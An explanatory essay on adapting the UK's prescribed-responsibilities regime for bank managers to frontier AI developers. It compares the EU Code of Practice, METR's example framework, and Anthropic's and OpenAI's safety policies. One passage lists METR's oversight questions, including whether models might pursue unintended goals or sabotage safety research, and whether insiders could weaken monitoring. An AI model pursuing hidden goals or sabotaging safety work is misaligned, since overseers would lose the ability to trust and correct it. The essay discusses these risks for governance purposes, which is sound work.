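# Drafting Prescribed Responsibilities for Named Managers at Frontier AI Developers

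## What prescribed responsibilities are and why they might be applied to AI developers

A prescribed responsibility is a duty that a regulator words in advance and that a firm must assign to a named senior manager. Banks in the United Kingdom have worked with a list of such duties since March 2016, and the regime has since spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Its purpose is to ensure that when something goes wrong in an area the regulator cares about, one identifiable person already knew they were responsible for that area. A regulator could take the same approach with companies that build AI models, but whether it should depends a good deal on how the approach has worked in finance.

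Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Leading developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities they regard as dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and which safeguards those capabilities require.

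### The problem after the 2008 crisis

British taxpayers bailed out several banks during the financial crisis, at a cash cost that peaked at £133 billion, but almost no senior bankers were penalised. In July 2012, after a further scandal over the rigging of the LIBOR interest rate, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a joint committee of both Houses, to examine the industry's standards and culture. Its final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), traced senior bankers' immunity to two excuses. The first was ignorance. Executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see, so they deliberately avoided seeing it. Where ignorance was not plausible, they used what the commission called the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects committed the murder together. They argued that everyone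 had been party to the decision, so no individual was to blame. The commission described the result as an "accountability firewall" that regulators had rarely been able to get through.

Under the older Approved Persons Regime, regulators vetted thousands of people before they could take up their posts, but did not set out what each person was responsible for. The commission thought the control this gave regulators was largely illusory. It also criticised the "three lines of defence", the arrangement in which business units manage their own risks, risk and compliance staff check the business units, and internal auditors check both. The commission concluded that this arrangement had blurred responsibilities and created a misplaced sense of security in the banks that adopted it.

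The commission proposed assigning every key responsibility in a bank to a specific senior individual, who would remain responsible even if they delegated the work or a committee made the decision. Its reasoning, which regulators have quoted ever since, was that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The commission also wanted harsher measures, including a criminal offence of reckless conduct and a reversed burden of proof. If a bank broke the rules, its senior people would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it.

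### The working parts of the UK regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave towards customers and markets. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) briefly explains how the parts fit together.

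The regulators first define a set of senior management functions, such as chief executive, head of finance, head of operations and chair of the board's risk committee. A firm needs their approval before appointing anyone to one of these roles. Under the old regime, the PRA had close to 14,800 pre-approved individuals at banks and insurers. By 2020 there were about 7,850 senior management functions, with some people holding more than one. The smaller number was meant to keep the regulators' attention on the people who make the major decisions.

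Prescribed responsibilities cover duties that do not belong to any particular role, and that each of several executives might reasonably assume a colleague was handling. They are separate from the duties that come with a role, such as the head of finance's responsibility for the firm's financial resources or the head of operations' responsibility for its internal operations and technology. The FCA's list, in the handbook chapter *SYSC 24 Senior managers and certification regime*, has 21 entries, ranging from oversight of internal audit to the protection of whistleblowers, though not every entry applies to every firm. The PRA keeps its own list. A firm must assign each applicable entry to an approved senior manager and make it clear who is responsible for each one.

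The FCA expects the holder of a prescribed responsibility to be senior and credible, with enough resources and authority to do the job. For most responsibilities, this means the most senior person who manages the area, or the most senior below the chief executive. For six, most of which concern oversight of other people's work, the FCA normally expects a non-executive director. Two managers should not normally hold a responsibility jointly, except in cases such as a job share or a handover. Firms may divide a responsibility into parts if they have a reason, but the parts must leave no gap, and more than two holders will seldom be acceptable. If a regulator let five executives share a responsibility, it would again be hard to hold any one of them accountable.

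Two documents record how responsibilities are allocated. A statement of responsibilities lists everything one named manager is answerable for. The firm gives it to the regulators and revises it when the manager's duties change. The responsibilities map covers the whole firm, showing who holds each duty and the reporting lines between them, so a supervisor who finds a problem can use it to identify the manager answerable for it.

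A regulator can sanction a manager who fails to take reasonable steps in their assigned area. Below the senior managers, the regime has a second tier, in which firms must certify every year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules apply to nearly everyone. These lower tiers matter less here because they don't assign duties to named individuals.

### One duty, from the rulebook to a person

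Entry (d) on the FCA's list covers financial crime. The manager who holds it is responsible for the firm's policies and procedures intended to prevent criminals from using the firm. An explanatory column links the entry to rules elsewhere in the handbook, including one that requires a firm to give a director or senior manager overall responsibility for its anti-money-laundering controls. A manager who accepts entry (d) therefore takes on a set of existing obligations.

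Banks already have a money laundering reporting officer, to whom staff report suspicious transactions. A bank may give entry (d) to this officer or to someone else. If it chooses someone else, that person's duty includes supervising the officer. Without that provision, a bank could appoint an executive for policy and an officer for day-to-day work, and each could later blame the other.

Suppose a bank gives the duty to an executive director, to whom the officer reports. The bank lists entry (d) in her statement of responsibilities, alongside her other responsibilities, and its responsibilities map shows the duty beside her name and the officer beneath her. Some years later, it turns out that a criminal group has been moving money through the bank. The supervisor does not have to work out from committee minutes who was in charge, because the bank had already recorded it. The supervisor can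 start by asking whether the director tested the controls, whether the officer had enough staff, and how she responded to warnings. She may have good answers, but she cannot say she didn't know she was responsible.

### The argument for named duties at AI developers

Some of the demand for personal accountability in AI comes from investors in the industry. One is Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a hair-supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI. In an October 2026 opinion piece in Fortune, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), he argues that AI executives stand to make billions from decisions in which they personally risk nothing, and that a fine on the company is merely an expense. He wants consequences for leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems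 from regulators and the public. He leaves it to others to decide whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

This is one investor's opinion, and he asks for legal liability, not a list of prescribed duties. But such a list could help his proposal. Most of his cases depend on what a leader knew or chose to ignore, and senior bankers had managed to avoid such knowledge. Assigning a duty beforehand establishes who was responsible for knowing.

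The case for the device itself rests on three premises:

1. Groups take the consequential decisions at frontier AI developers.
2. Groups diffuse responsibility.
3. A named holder with a written duty reduces the diffusion.

If all three are true, a regulator that wants somebody to answer for those decisions has a good reason to require named holders.

The first premise is a generalisation about how large technology companies work. Before a company releases a new model, researchers train it, a different team tests it for dangerous capabilities, security engineers protect the weights, product staff choose a date, and executives approve the release, perhaps on a committee's advice. Each group sees only part of this process. The premise would not hold at a company where a founder decided everything alone, and a list of responsibilities there would do little more than record what everyone already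 knew.

The best support for the second premise is the record of the banks, which may apply less strongly to AI developers. The commission thought that many banks had become too big and too complex to manage, with federal structures that no one at the centre controlled. A younger company with fewer layers may have less of this problem. But the two excuses that the commission described require only that several people take part in a decision and that each has a reason not to take responsibility for it. This can happen at any AI developer under commercial pressure to release its next model.

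The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A named duty might work both before an incident and after it. Beforehand, a manager who expects to be questioned has a reason to find out what is happening, ask for staff and money, and object while objecting can still help. Tsetis describes this from his own experience. A checklist covered what to test in his supplements, but his own legal exposure made him worry about what it had left out. Afterwards, the regulator knows whom to ask. A named duty could have the second effect without the first, in which case it would only provide people to blame.

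The most serious worry about the argument is that a company could give the duty for safety to an executive who has no power to delay a release. Responsibility would then be as diffuse as before, and the company would also have a scapegoat. The FCA's guidance that holders must have sufficient authority and resources is aimed at this danger, but it is only guidance, and how it applied to an AI developer would depend on who in the company can actually stop a release. A milder worry is that the other executives and the board may take less care once one colleague has the duty. When the PRA asked firms about a version of this worry in 2020, most replied that individual duties complemented the board's collective responsibility, although a few reported some tension.

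### How well naming people has worked in finance

The fullest evidence on the third premise comes from the same evaluation. In early 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 answered. Among the senior managers who replied, 94 per cent thought that the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, as did 96 per cent of the staff who administer the regime inside firms. More relevantly, 79 per cent of firms reported a good effect on the clarity of board responsibilities, and many said that the regime had led them to spell out more clearly who had authority over what. In a separate internal survey, about 70 per cent of the PRA's own supervisors said that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. In letters to firms, supervisors also increasingly asked for the name of the manager who would deal with a given risk, in line with a 2018 speech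 in which the PRA's head, Sam Woods, promised to ask "which senior manager is on the hook".

The main weakness of such figures is that the PRA asked firms it supervises whether its own rules were working, and asked only for their impressions. The PRA conceded that the results called for caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, an article on the website of a professional body for the securities industry, also pointed out that the surveyed firms made up less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 that the PRA regulates. The sample size is a lesser concern, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 reasonably well.

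Later figures have the same weakness to a greater degree. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2025) reports on 140 responses to a 2023 discussion paper. Of the respondents, 88 per cent agreed that the regime made it easier to hold individuals to account, and 82 per cent agreed that individual accountability supported safety, soundness and good conduct. The respondents chose to write in, so they are not a representative sample.

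Some evidence comes from an industry body, the Banking Standards Board, which asked employees of its member firms every year whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016, the year the regime began, to 66 per cent in 2019. Employees have less reason than managers to overstate the regime's success, and the question is close to a direct test of what the regime was meant to change. But the rise was modest, the survey's population widened over the period, and new rules on bankers' pay applied to the same executives. There was also no comparison group of banks without named duties.

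Records of what firms and regulators did are less encouraging than the opinions. A firm must notify the regulators when it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules, and in about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers. It had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and the cases it had brought by 2020 mostly concerned breaches of the older standards. Banks and insurers did cut the pay of responsible individuals after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything to the pay rules that preceded it. The low counts could mean that managers behaved well or that firms were reluctant to report them. None of these figures is direct evidence that naming people prevented failures, but the third premise depends only on the weaker claim that naming people makes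 it clearer who is responsible, and the evidence for that is reasonably good.

The regime also had drawbacks, some of which bear directly on AI. Half of the firms surveyed reported that it had made the industry more averse to risk. This may lead a bank to refuse a loan to a sound borrower, but a regulator might welcome extra caution from a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model. However, some firms attributed part of the effect to uncertainty about how much they had to document, and defensive paperwork does not improve safety. Some also found it hard to assign certain duties, including capital funding and liquidity, to one person. AI developers are likely to have the same difficulty wherever research and product work overlap.

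The regime may also make recruitment harder. Some people the PRA consulted found it hard to attract candidates from information technology and digital services, partly because few were available and partly, it seems, because they didn't know the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the finance ministry's response to a consultation that drew 58 replies, records that several firms found individual accountability put off international candidates, particularly Americans. This may matter for frontier AI developers, most of which are American technology companies. However, 83 per cent of firms in the 2020 survey said the regime had not made senior roles hard to fill.

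In the same document, the Treasury keeps individual accountability for senior managers but proposes to remove some of the detail surrounding it from legislation. After a decade of the regime, the government and the regulators want to halve its burden on firms, and the Treasury now considers that several of the statutory requirements bring no further improvement in governance or conduct. It intends to remove the annual certification of lower-ranking staff and the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the statute, and to let the regulators set whatever requirements they think proportionate in their own rulebooks. According to the law firm HFW, the bill containing these changes entered the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The government objects to the statutory detail because it obliged firms to file a new statement for small or temporary changes. AI developers reorganise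 more often than banks do, so a statute that set out their managers' duties in similar detail could draw the same objection sooner.

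## Who is responsible for AI risk under current codes and company policies

Frontier AI developers already assign some responsibility for the dangers of their models, partly to follow a European code and partly under their own safety frameworks. A regulator that drafted prescribed responsibilities would be adding to or replacing these arrangements, so it would need to know which person or committee holds each duty now and whether they can make decisions or only advise.

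### The four responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Roughly, this is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. A company can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, and rely on it to show that it meets these duties, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, assesses whether the company complies.

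Measure 8.1, under Commitment 8 of the Code's safety and security chapter, requires a company to define clearly who is responsible for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". The company must divide four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) among the board in its supervisory role or another independent body, the executives, the operational teams, and any internal and external auditors. How it divides them depends on its structure and complexity. Taken alone, this measure would allow almost any clear organisation chart.

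The measure also includes more specific conditions. A company that meets all of them, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

| Responsibility | What it covers | Holder under the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing the processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more other independent bodies |
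| Ownership | Managing the risks, including those processes and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the core activities that may create the risks, such as the head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring the processes, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those core activities |
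| Assurance | Giving the board or another independent body assurance that the processes are adequate | A relevant party, such as the head of internal audit, with support from internal audit and, as appropriate, outside reviewers |

The presumption works as a safe harbour. A company with a different arrangement may still comply, but it would have to defend that arrangement on its merits. The two most demanding conditions are that risk owners run research or product and that the monitoring executive runs neither. These conditions therefore apply only to companies that want the presumption, though a cautious legal department probably will want it.

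Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, get easier conditions. They may give oversight mainly to one board member, and their monitoring executive may also run research or product. Their oversight can therefore be closer to the UK's method than a large company's, because they can identify a single director as responsible rather than a committee. A regulator of AI developers could remove this difference by also naming the committee's chair, as UK regulators do with banks.

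### Why the heads of research and product own the risk

The scheme closely resembles the "three lines of defence" that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards criticised for blurring responsibilities in banks. The Code improves on the arrangement the commission described by assigning each responsibility to identified executives or bodies, though whether that is enough depends on how clearly the responsibilities are separated.

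There is a good argument for making the head of research a risk owner. This person directs the training of new models, controls much of the staff and computing power, and is often among the first to hear that a model has learned something dangerous. If the duty went instead to a safety executive who controlled none of this, that executive could object to a training run but might be unable to change it, and the head of research could plead ignorance, as senior bankers did.

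The argument against making the heads of research and product responsible for risk is that a company judges them by how capable their models are and how well those models sell. An executive who will miss a commercial target if a test goes badly has a reason to prefer an easier test. The Code keeps the monitoring executive out of research and product so that this person can counter that incentive.

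However, Measure 8.1 gives the monitoring executive no authority to stop anything. Suppose a head of product wants to release a model next week, but the chief risk officer thinks the tests of whether it helps with cyberattacks were too short. The head of product owns the risk. The chief risk officer can monitor it and presumably take the disagreement to the board committee that oversees the process. The measure does not settle which executive prevails if the committee does nothing before the release date.

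The wording also leaves some doubt about who should judge the risk. Ownership includes managing the "systemic risk assessment" processes, which the Code's glossary defines to include deciding whether a risk is acceptable. On that reading, the head of product manages the process that clears their own model. But support and monitoring includes "conducting risk assessments", so the chief risk officer could claim the same judgement. A company could assign it to either executive and still follow the Code. If it never chose, each executive could say after an incident that the other had been responsible for the judgement, much as the bankers did. A prescribed responsibility for capability assessments would have to separate running the tests from accepting the result.

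Several people can also share ownership. The presumption refers to "suitable members" of the executive management, who pass lower-level duties to managers of particular research domains or products. This is realistic for a large developer, where nobody could follow every experiment. But the Code, unlike the FCA's guidance, sets no limit on the number of holders. If the heads of research and product both own a model's risks, someone still has to decide when responsibility passes from one to the other, and either could plausibly be responsible for a model that staff use internally for months before release.

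The term "management body" poses a smaller difficulty. The Code defines it as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, that both directs the company and supervises its executives. European company law provides for such organs, but in a typical American company the directors supervise, appointed officers manage, and the head of research usually has no seat on the board. The Code gives the head of research as an example, so the sensible reading is that the term means senior executives. The FCA describes the holder by function, which would be easier to apply to American developers.

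The Code also gives the regulator less information about individuals, and less power over them, than the UK regime does. A signatory's safety framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and the company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. But under Commitment 8, the AI Office does not approve the people given these responsibilities. Only the company makes the commitment, so a head of research who manages a risk badly may lose their job but has not breached any duty to the regulator.

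### Resources for the people responsible

Measure 8.2 requires the board and senior executives to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources must include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

Including computing power makes sense in this industry. Thorough testing means running a model many times, often on the same scarce machines that researchers want for training the next model and product teams want for serving customers. A safety team with a large budget but no machines could not finish its tests. Access to information also matters, because a developer may keep its most capable models for internal use, and an executive who knows only about the released ones would misjudge the risk.

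The four do not include authority, which the FCA expects alongside resources. This omission matters most for the monitoring executive. The Code comes closest in Measure 8.3, on risk culture. Its examples of a healthy culture include giving staff who assess risk enough independence, letting people challenge decisions, and not retaliating against those who report systemic risks to the authorities. These would help an executive to object, but the executive could still be overruled.

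### METR's example wording

The Code leaves companies to write their own allocation of responsibilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has published an example for any developer to copy. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025 version) is written as the policy of a hypothetical developer and closely follows the Code. It provides wording for the duties and lists the possible holders as options in square brackets. For risk ownership, the developer chooses from the head of research, the head of product and any other heads of activities that produce systemic risk. Those chosen "will take direct responsibility" for managing the risks and the response to serious incidents.

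In a revision that November, METR (2025) replaced several of these options with firmer choices. The risk owner is now one person, the head of research or of product, who delegates to the managers below them. The chief risk officer, or a vice-president for safety and security, supports and monitors but must not be the risk owner. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board and has enough access to interview researchers, attend meetings and commission outside audits.

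Under the revision, the board-level committee must also meet at least quarterly and have members with enough expertise in risk. They take serious concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive. This partly solves the problem of the outvoted chief risk officer, but a committee that meets every three months could still miss a release that the company prepared in three weeks, unless the risk officer could also call a meeting.

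For a drafter, the most useful change is that in November METR added questions that the people with responsibilities should be able to get answered. In August, it had only repeated the Code's phrase about access to necessary information and knowledge. The new questions include whether the company's internal models are far more capable than the public knows, whether models might be pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and whether models could sabotage safety research or security. They also cover how hard it would be for a few insiders to copy the weights, weaken the monitoring or divert a large share of the computing power. Independent third parties would answer such questions at least quarterly, and the company would share their report privately with its board and with government bodies.

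A list like this makes it harder for managers to plead ignorance. A manager who received a written answer about sabotage in March could hardly claim in June never to have considered it. But companies adopt METR's example voluntarily and can delete any part they dislike. METR also cautions that the text may not fully adhere to the Code and does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

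### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Among the large developers, Anthropic has a post that looks rather like a named manager. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, a Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer has six listed duties:

1. proposing updates to the policy
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
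3. reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
4. overseeing its implementation, including whether it has sufficient resources
5. receiving and dealing with reports of possible noncompliance
6. making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it

Version 3.4 of the policy, current in July 2026, also sets out who approves the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and certain internal ones. Its own experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. They promptly report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that can appoint some of the company's directors.

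In ordinary cases, the board and the trust learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. However, both must approve the Risk Report if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models already create. This requirement makes sense because a company under competitive pressure could use that argument to justify releasing almost anything its rivals had already released. But the chief executive and the officer will probably be the first to judge whether the argument played a major role, even though the rule exists to limit their discretion.

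Read literally, joint approval requires both the chief executive and the officer to agree, so either could block a plan. That could be valuable if the officer were willing to block the chief executive. But it also lets each blame the other, which is the usual objection to giving two people the same responsibility. A regulator could keep the double approval and still make one of them answerable for the quality of the assessment.

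The officer's duties fall under more than one of the Code's divisions of responsibility. The same person approves decisions, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, interprets it and hears complaints about breaches of it. Anthropic has partly addressed the conflict between these duties by letting staff take complaints to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on complaints, and about once a year an outside party reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures. However, if the officer also ran research, the company would need another executive to meet the Code's condition for support and monitoring.

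Version 3.2 of the policy, effective from 29 April 2026, expanded the trust's role. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), it allowed the trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and it made regular briefings of the trust a formal requirement. The trust therefore has decision rights over who examines the evidence, but the chief executive and the officer still decide on release in most cases.

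Version 3.2 was the third since February, and version 3.3 followed within a month. The change log makes the revisions easy to follow, and nothing about them suggests bad faith. But a company that can give its trustees a power by revising a policy can usually take it away the same way. A prescribed responsibility would stay in force through such revisions, although it would still need a suitable holder after each one.

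### OpenAI's advisers, leadership and legal entities

OpenAI assigns responsibility for AI risk in two documents. The older is its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company oversees the framework and recommends what safeguards a new model needs. OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight" of the decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the second version, explains that the group's recommendations can range from approving a deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections.

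To its credit, OpenAI clearly separates advice from decisions. The people who best understand the tests put their view on record, and a leader who rejects it has to do so knowingly. But these advisers cannot enforce their view, so a regulator that held them accountable for a release would be punishing them for a decision they did not make. A prescribed responsibility for release would go to the named person who acts as OpenAI Leadership. The advisory group could reasonably answer for the quality of its advice, though a single holder of that responsibility, such as the group's chair, would be easier to question than the whole group.

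The committee's position shows why "oversight" is a difficult word to put in a duty. It can mean a right to receive reports, a right to ask for reconsideration, or a power to reverse a decision. When a release goes wrong, a director who could have reversed the decision has much more to explain than one who could only receive reports, because she has to say why she let it stand. A drafter should therefore specify which of these powers the overseer has.

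OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The framework is the document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and it is also the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU Code. OpenAI stated that the older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

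Its section on the allocation of responsibility makes one company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the Californian law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the group decides on deployment.

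A regulator that knows only the responsible legal entity knows whom to contact and fine, but not which executive should have noticed a problem. A prescribed responsibility is meant to identify that executive. The Irish board's oversight may also be limited, because a subsidiary's directors may have little influence over a model that another part of the group develops. Even diligent, well-informed directors could have no practical way to delay a release. OpenAI's fuller framework, which the AI Office is entitled to see, may well identify executives, but the public cannot check the allocation of responsibility from the summary.

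The same document does mention individual posts. The head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel may all propose changes to the framework, as may the Safety Advisory Group and executive leadership. The legal department oversees updates, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. The right to propose changes does not make these people responsible for the risks themselves, but the list does show that OpenAI already has senior people in most of the areas a regulator would care about. The chief information security officer, for example, is an obvious candidate to answer for protecting model weights.

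The table sets out the main allocations at the two companies.

| Duty | Holder | Person or body | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: approve Risk Reports and the plans that depend on them | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two people | Decide |
| Anthropic: approve a Risk Report when marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Two bodies | Decide |
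| Anthropic: choose external reviewers | Company selects; trust must approve; board is consulted | Company and two bodies | Trust can refuse; board advises |
| Anthropic: interpret and implement the policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | One person | Decides |
| OpenAI: recommend safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Body | Advises |
| OpenAI: accept or reject recommendations | OpenAI Leadership | Senior management | Decides |
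| OpenAI: oversee those decisions | Safety and Security Committee | Board committee | Oversees |
| OpenAI: oversee systemic risk for EU purposes | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Body | Oversees |
| OpenAI: comply with Californian law | OpenAI OpCo LLC | Company | Answers to the state |

At both companies, senior management makes most decisions and the board supervises. Only Anthropic has a single officer with a published list of duties, including some decision-making powers. A UK-style statement of responsibilities could reuse much of that list with little change. At OpenAI, a drafter would first have to replace "Leadership" and the two legal entities with named people.

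### Other developers and the White House accord

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which have divided responsibility in different ways. Google DeepMind has used internal councils to review its response to dangerous capabilities. Its parent company, Google, issued a new version of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in April 2026. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the decision on a model to a leadership team without specifying its members. xAI's framework provides for risk owners, each responsible for a particular risk.

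Of these, xAI's design is the closest in form to a prescribed responsibility, because it assigns one risk to one person. Its value would depend on how senior the owners were. A junior engineer who owned the risk of cyberattacks could write an excellent report and still have no influence on the release. The UK regime avoids this by requiring the responsible managers to be senior and approved by the regulator. Councils and leadership teams have plenty of collective authority, but an outsider cannot tell which member should have acted.

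The US federal government has preferred a voluntary arrangement. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord that September. Its four layers include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it names no individual as responsible for any of them. The auditor and the committee correspond fairly closely to assurance and oversight in the EU Code. Ownership has no such clear counterpart in the accord, so a company could set up every layer without any executive agreeing to answer for a particular model.

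## What a well-drafted responsibility says

A company can give a duty to the right executive and still word it so loosely that nobody can tell afterwards whether she performed it. The word "oversight" is often this loose in AI codes and company policies. UK financial regulators have had ten years to refine their wording. The FCA's list, last updated in July 2026, is a good model for drafters because its 21 entries require noticeably different things.

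### What the verbs ask for

The table shows five kinds of task in the list.

| What the holder does | Example from the FCA's list |
|---|---|
| Answers for compliance | The firm's compliance with the rules on looking after clients' money and assets |
| Manages a process | The firm's risk management processes in the UK |
| Leads and monitors | Policies for training board members |
| Oversees performance | The work of the compliance function |
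| Safeguards independence | The compliance function's freedom from interference |

A manager who is responsible for compliance must answer for the result. If the firm breaks the client-asset rules, the supervisor can ask her why, whoever made the mistake. But the regulator can sanction her only if she failed to take reasonable steps. The FCA writes this standard into the duty in one entry, for firms that outsource internal audit, where the manager must take "reasonable steps to ensure" that the internal auditors are independent of the external ones.

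Responsibility for managing a process is narrower than responsibility for its result. The manager runs the process, and after a bad result she can defend herself by showing that the process was sound. An overseer has less to do, since other people do the work, but she must notice when they do it badly.

For the compliance and risk functions, the FCA pairs "oversight of the performance of" the function with "safeguarding the independence of" it. This is sensible because a director who only oversaw the risk function's performance might press it to be faster and more agreeable. Protecting only its independence, however, might lead the director to shield a head of risk who was bad at the job. The team that tests an AI company's models for dangerous abilities needs both oversight and protection, because colleagues with a launch date have an incentive to hurry it.

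Small differences between verbs can leave gaps in responsibility. The manager responsible for training board members leads the development of the training policies and monitors whether they work in practice. The manager responsible for training other senior managers only monitors the policies, so the firm has to decide who writes them. This does little harm in training, but if a regulator worded the responsibility for an AI model's safeguards the same way, an executive could fulfil it by monitoring a bad policy that nobody in particular had a duty to write.

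Another entry makes one person responsible for the development and maintenance of the firm's business model "by the governing body", which is work the whole board does. The same approach could suit an AI developer where a committee makes the important decisions, because the holder could answer for whether the committee met, saw the evidence and reached a decision, without having the only vote.

### Where a duty begins and ends

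The duty for the responsibilities map shows how to exclude something from a responsibility. Its holder is responsible for "compliance with the requirements of the regulatory system about" the map, but the FCA adds that this "does not include allocating responsibilities recorded in" it. The entry on the senior managers regime makes the same exception for statements of responsibilities. Without these exceptions, a compliance officer could have to answer for the chief executive's decision to give an important duty to an unsuitable colleague.

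An AI developer would need a similar exception for whoever maintains its safety framework. That person may know the document better than anyone but have had no say in the decisions made under it. But an exception is safe only if someone else is responsible for what it excludes, so a drafter should identify that person for each exception.

Two duties in the FCA's list keep one senior manager responsible for a whole area, whichever structure the firm chooses. If the money laundering reporting officer does not hold the financial crime duty, whoever does must supervise that officer. A firm may include certain day-to-day compliance tasks in the client-assets duty, and if it does not, the holder supervises whoever performs them. This approach would be especially useful for AI developers, since one may have a separate head of safeguards while another leaves the work to its head of research.

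The FCA can keep its entries short because it has a large rulebook to refer to. In the entries on the risk and compliance functions, "independence" means only as much independence as other rules require, and the duties apply only as far as those rules apply to the firm. A new AI regulator would have fewer rules to refer to. If it referred to the developer's own safety framework instead, the company could narrow an executive's legal duty by editing the framework. The regulator would have to put the minimum content in the duty itself or control changes to the framework.

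The scope of a responsibility needs similar care. The FCA states that the chapter containing the list is "not limited to regulated activities". The chapter has no territorial limit for a UK firm, but for an overseas firm it covers only the activities of the UK branch. That limit is reasonable for a foreign bank, because its home regulator supervises the rest. But an American AI developer might train its models in the United States and do little in London except sell access to them. If an AI regulator copied the branch rule, the company could allocate responsibilities that cover only sales, leaving no manager responsible for training.

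Whatever the wording, a firm must allocate the duties so that it is clear who holds each one. A firm that fails to do this breaks a rule even if nothing has gone wrong yet, so it has a reason to settle difficult boundaries between duties early.

### Outcomes, processes and single decisions

Suppose a user gets round the safeguards a developer added to stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. What the responsible manager has to explain depends on whether her duty concerns an outcome, a process or a decision.

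If she is responsible for the outcome, meaning that the model gives no such help, she has to account for the failure itself. If she is responsible for a process, such as regular testing of the safeguards, she may have a complete answer if the tests took place and were good. If her duty was to approve the safeguards before release, the supervisor will look mainly at what she knew when she approved them.

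Outcome duties are attractive because paperwork cannot satisfy them. But nobody can yet guarantee how a model will respond to every possible request, so a sensible executive might refuse the job, or accept it and rely entirely on having taken reasonable steps. Process duties are easier to check but also easier to satisfy by box-ticking. A decision duty suits a moment that everyone can identify, such as a release, but it does not require anyone to pay attention afterwards.

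None of the FCA's 21 entries assigns a single decision, such as whether to make a particular loan. This suits banks because much of their risk builds up through thousands of smaller decisions, even though one acquisition can ruin a bank. It is therefore better to make someone responsible for the system that produces those decisions. A frontier AI developer releases only a handful of major models a year, and one bad release could do great harm. Its list would need to make managers responsible for processes, as the UK's does, and also for some individual decisions.

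### Shared and divided duties

Two managers can share a duty, so that each holds all of it, or divide it, so that each holds a part. If the heads of research and product shared the duty for a model's safeguards, both would answer for anything that went wrong with the safeguards. If they divided it, the head of research might answer for designing the safeguards and the head of product for keeping them switched on in the company's apps.

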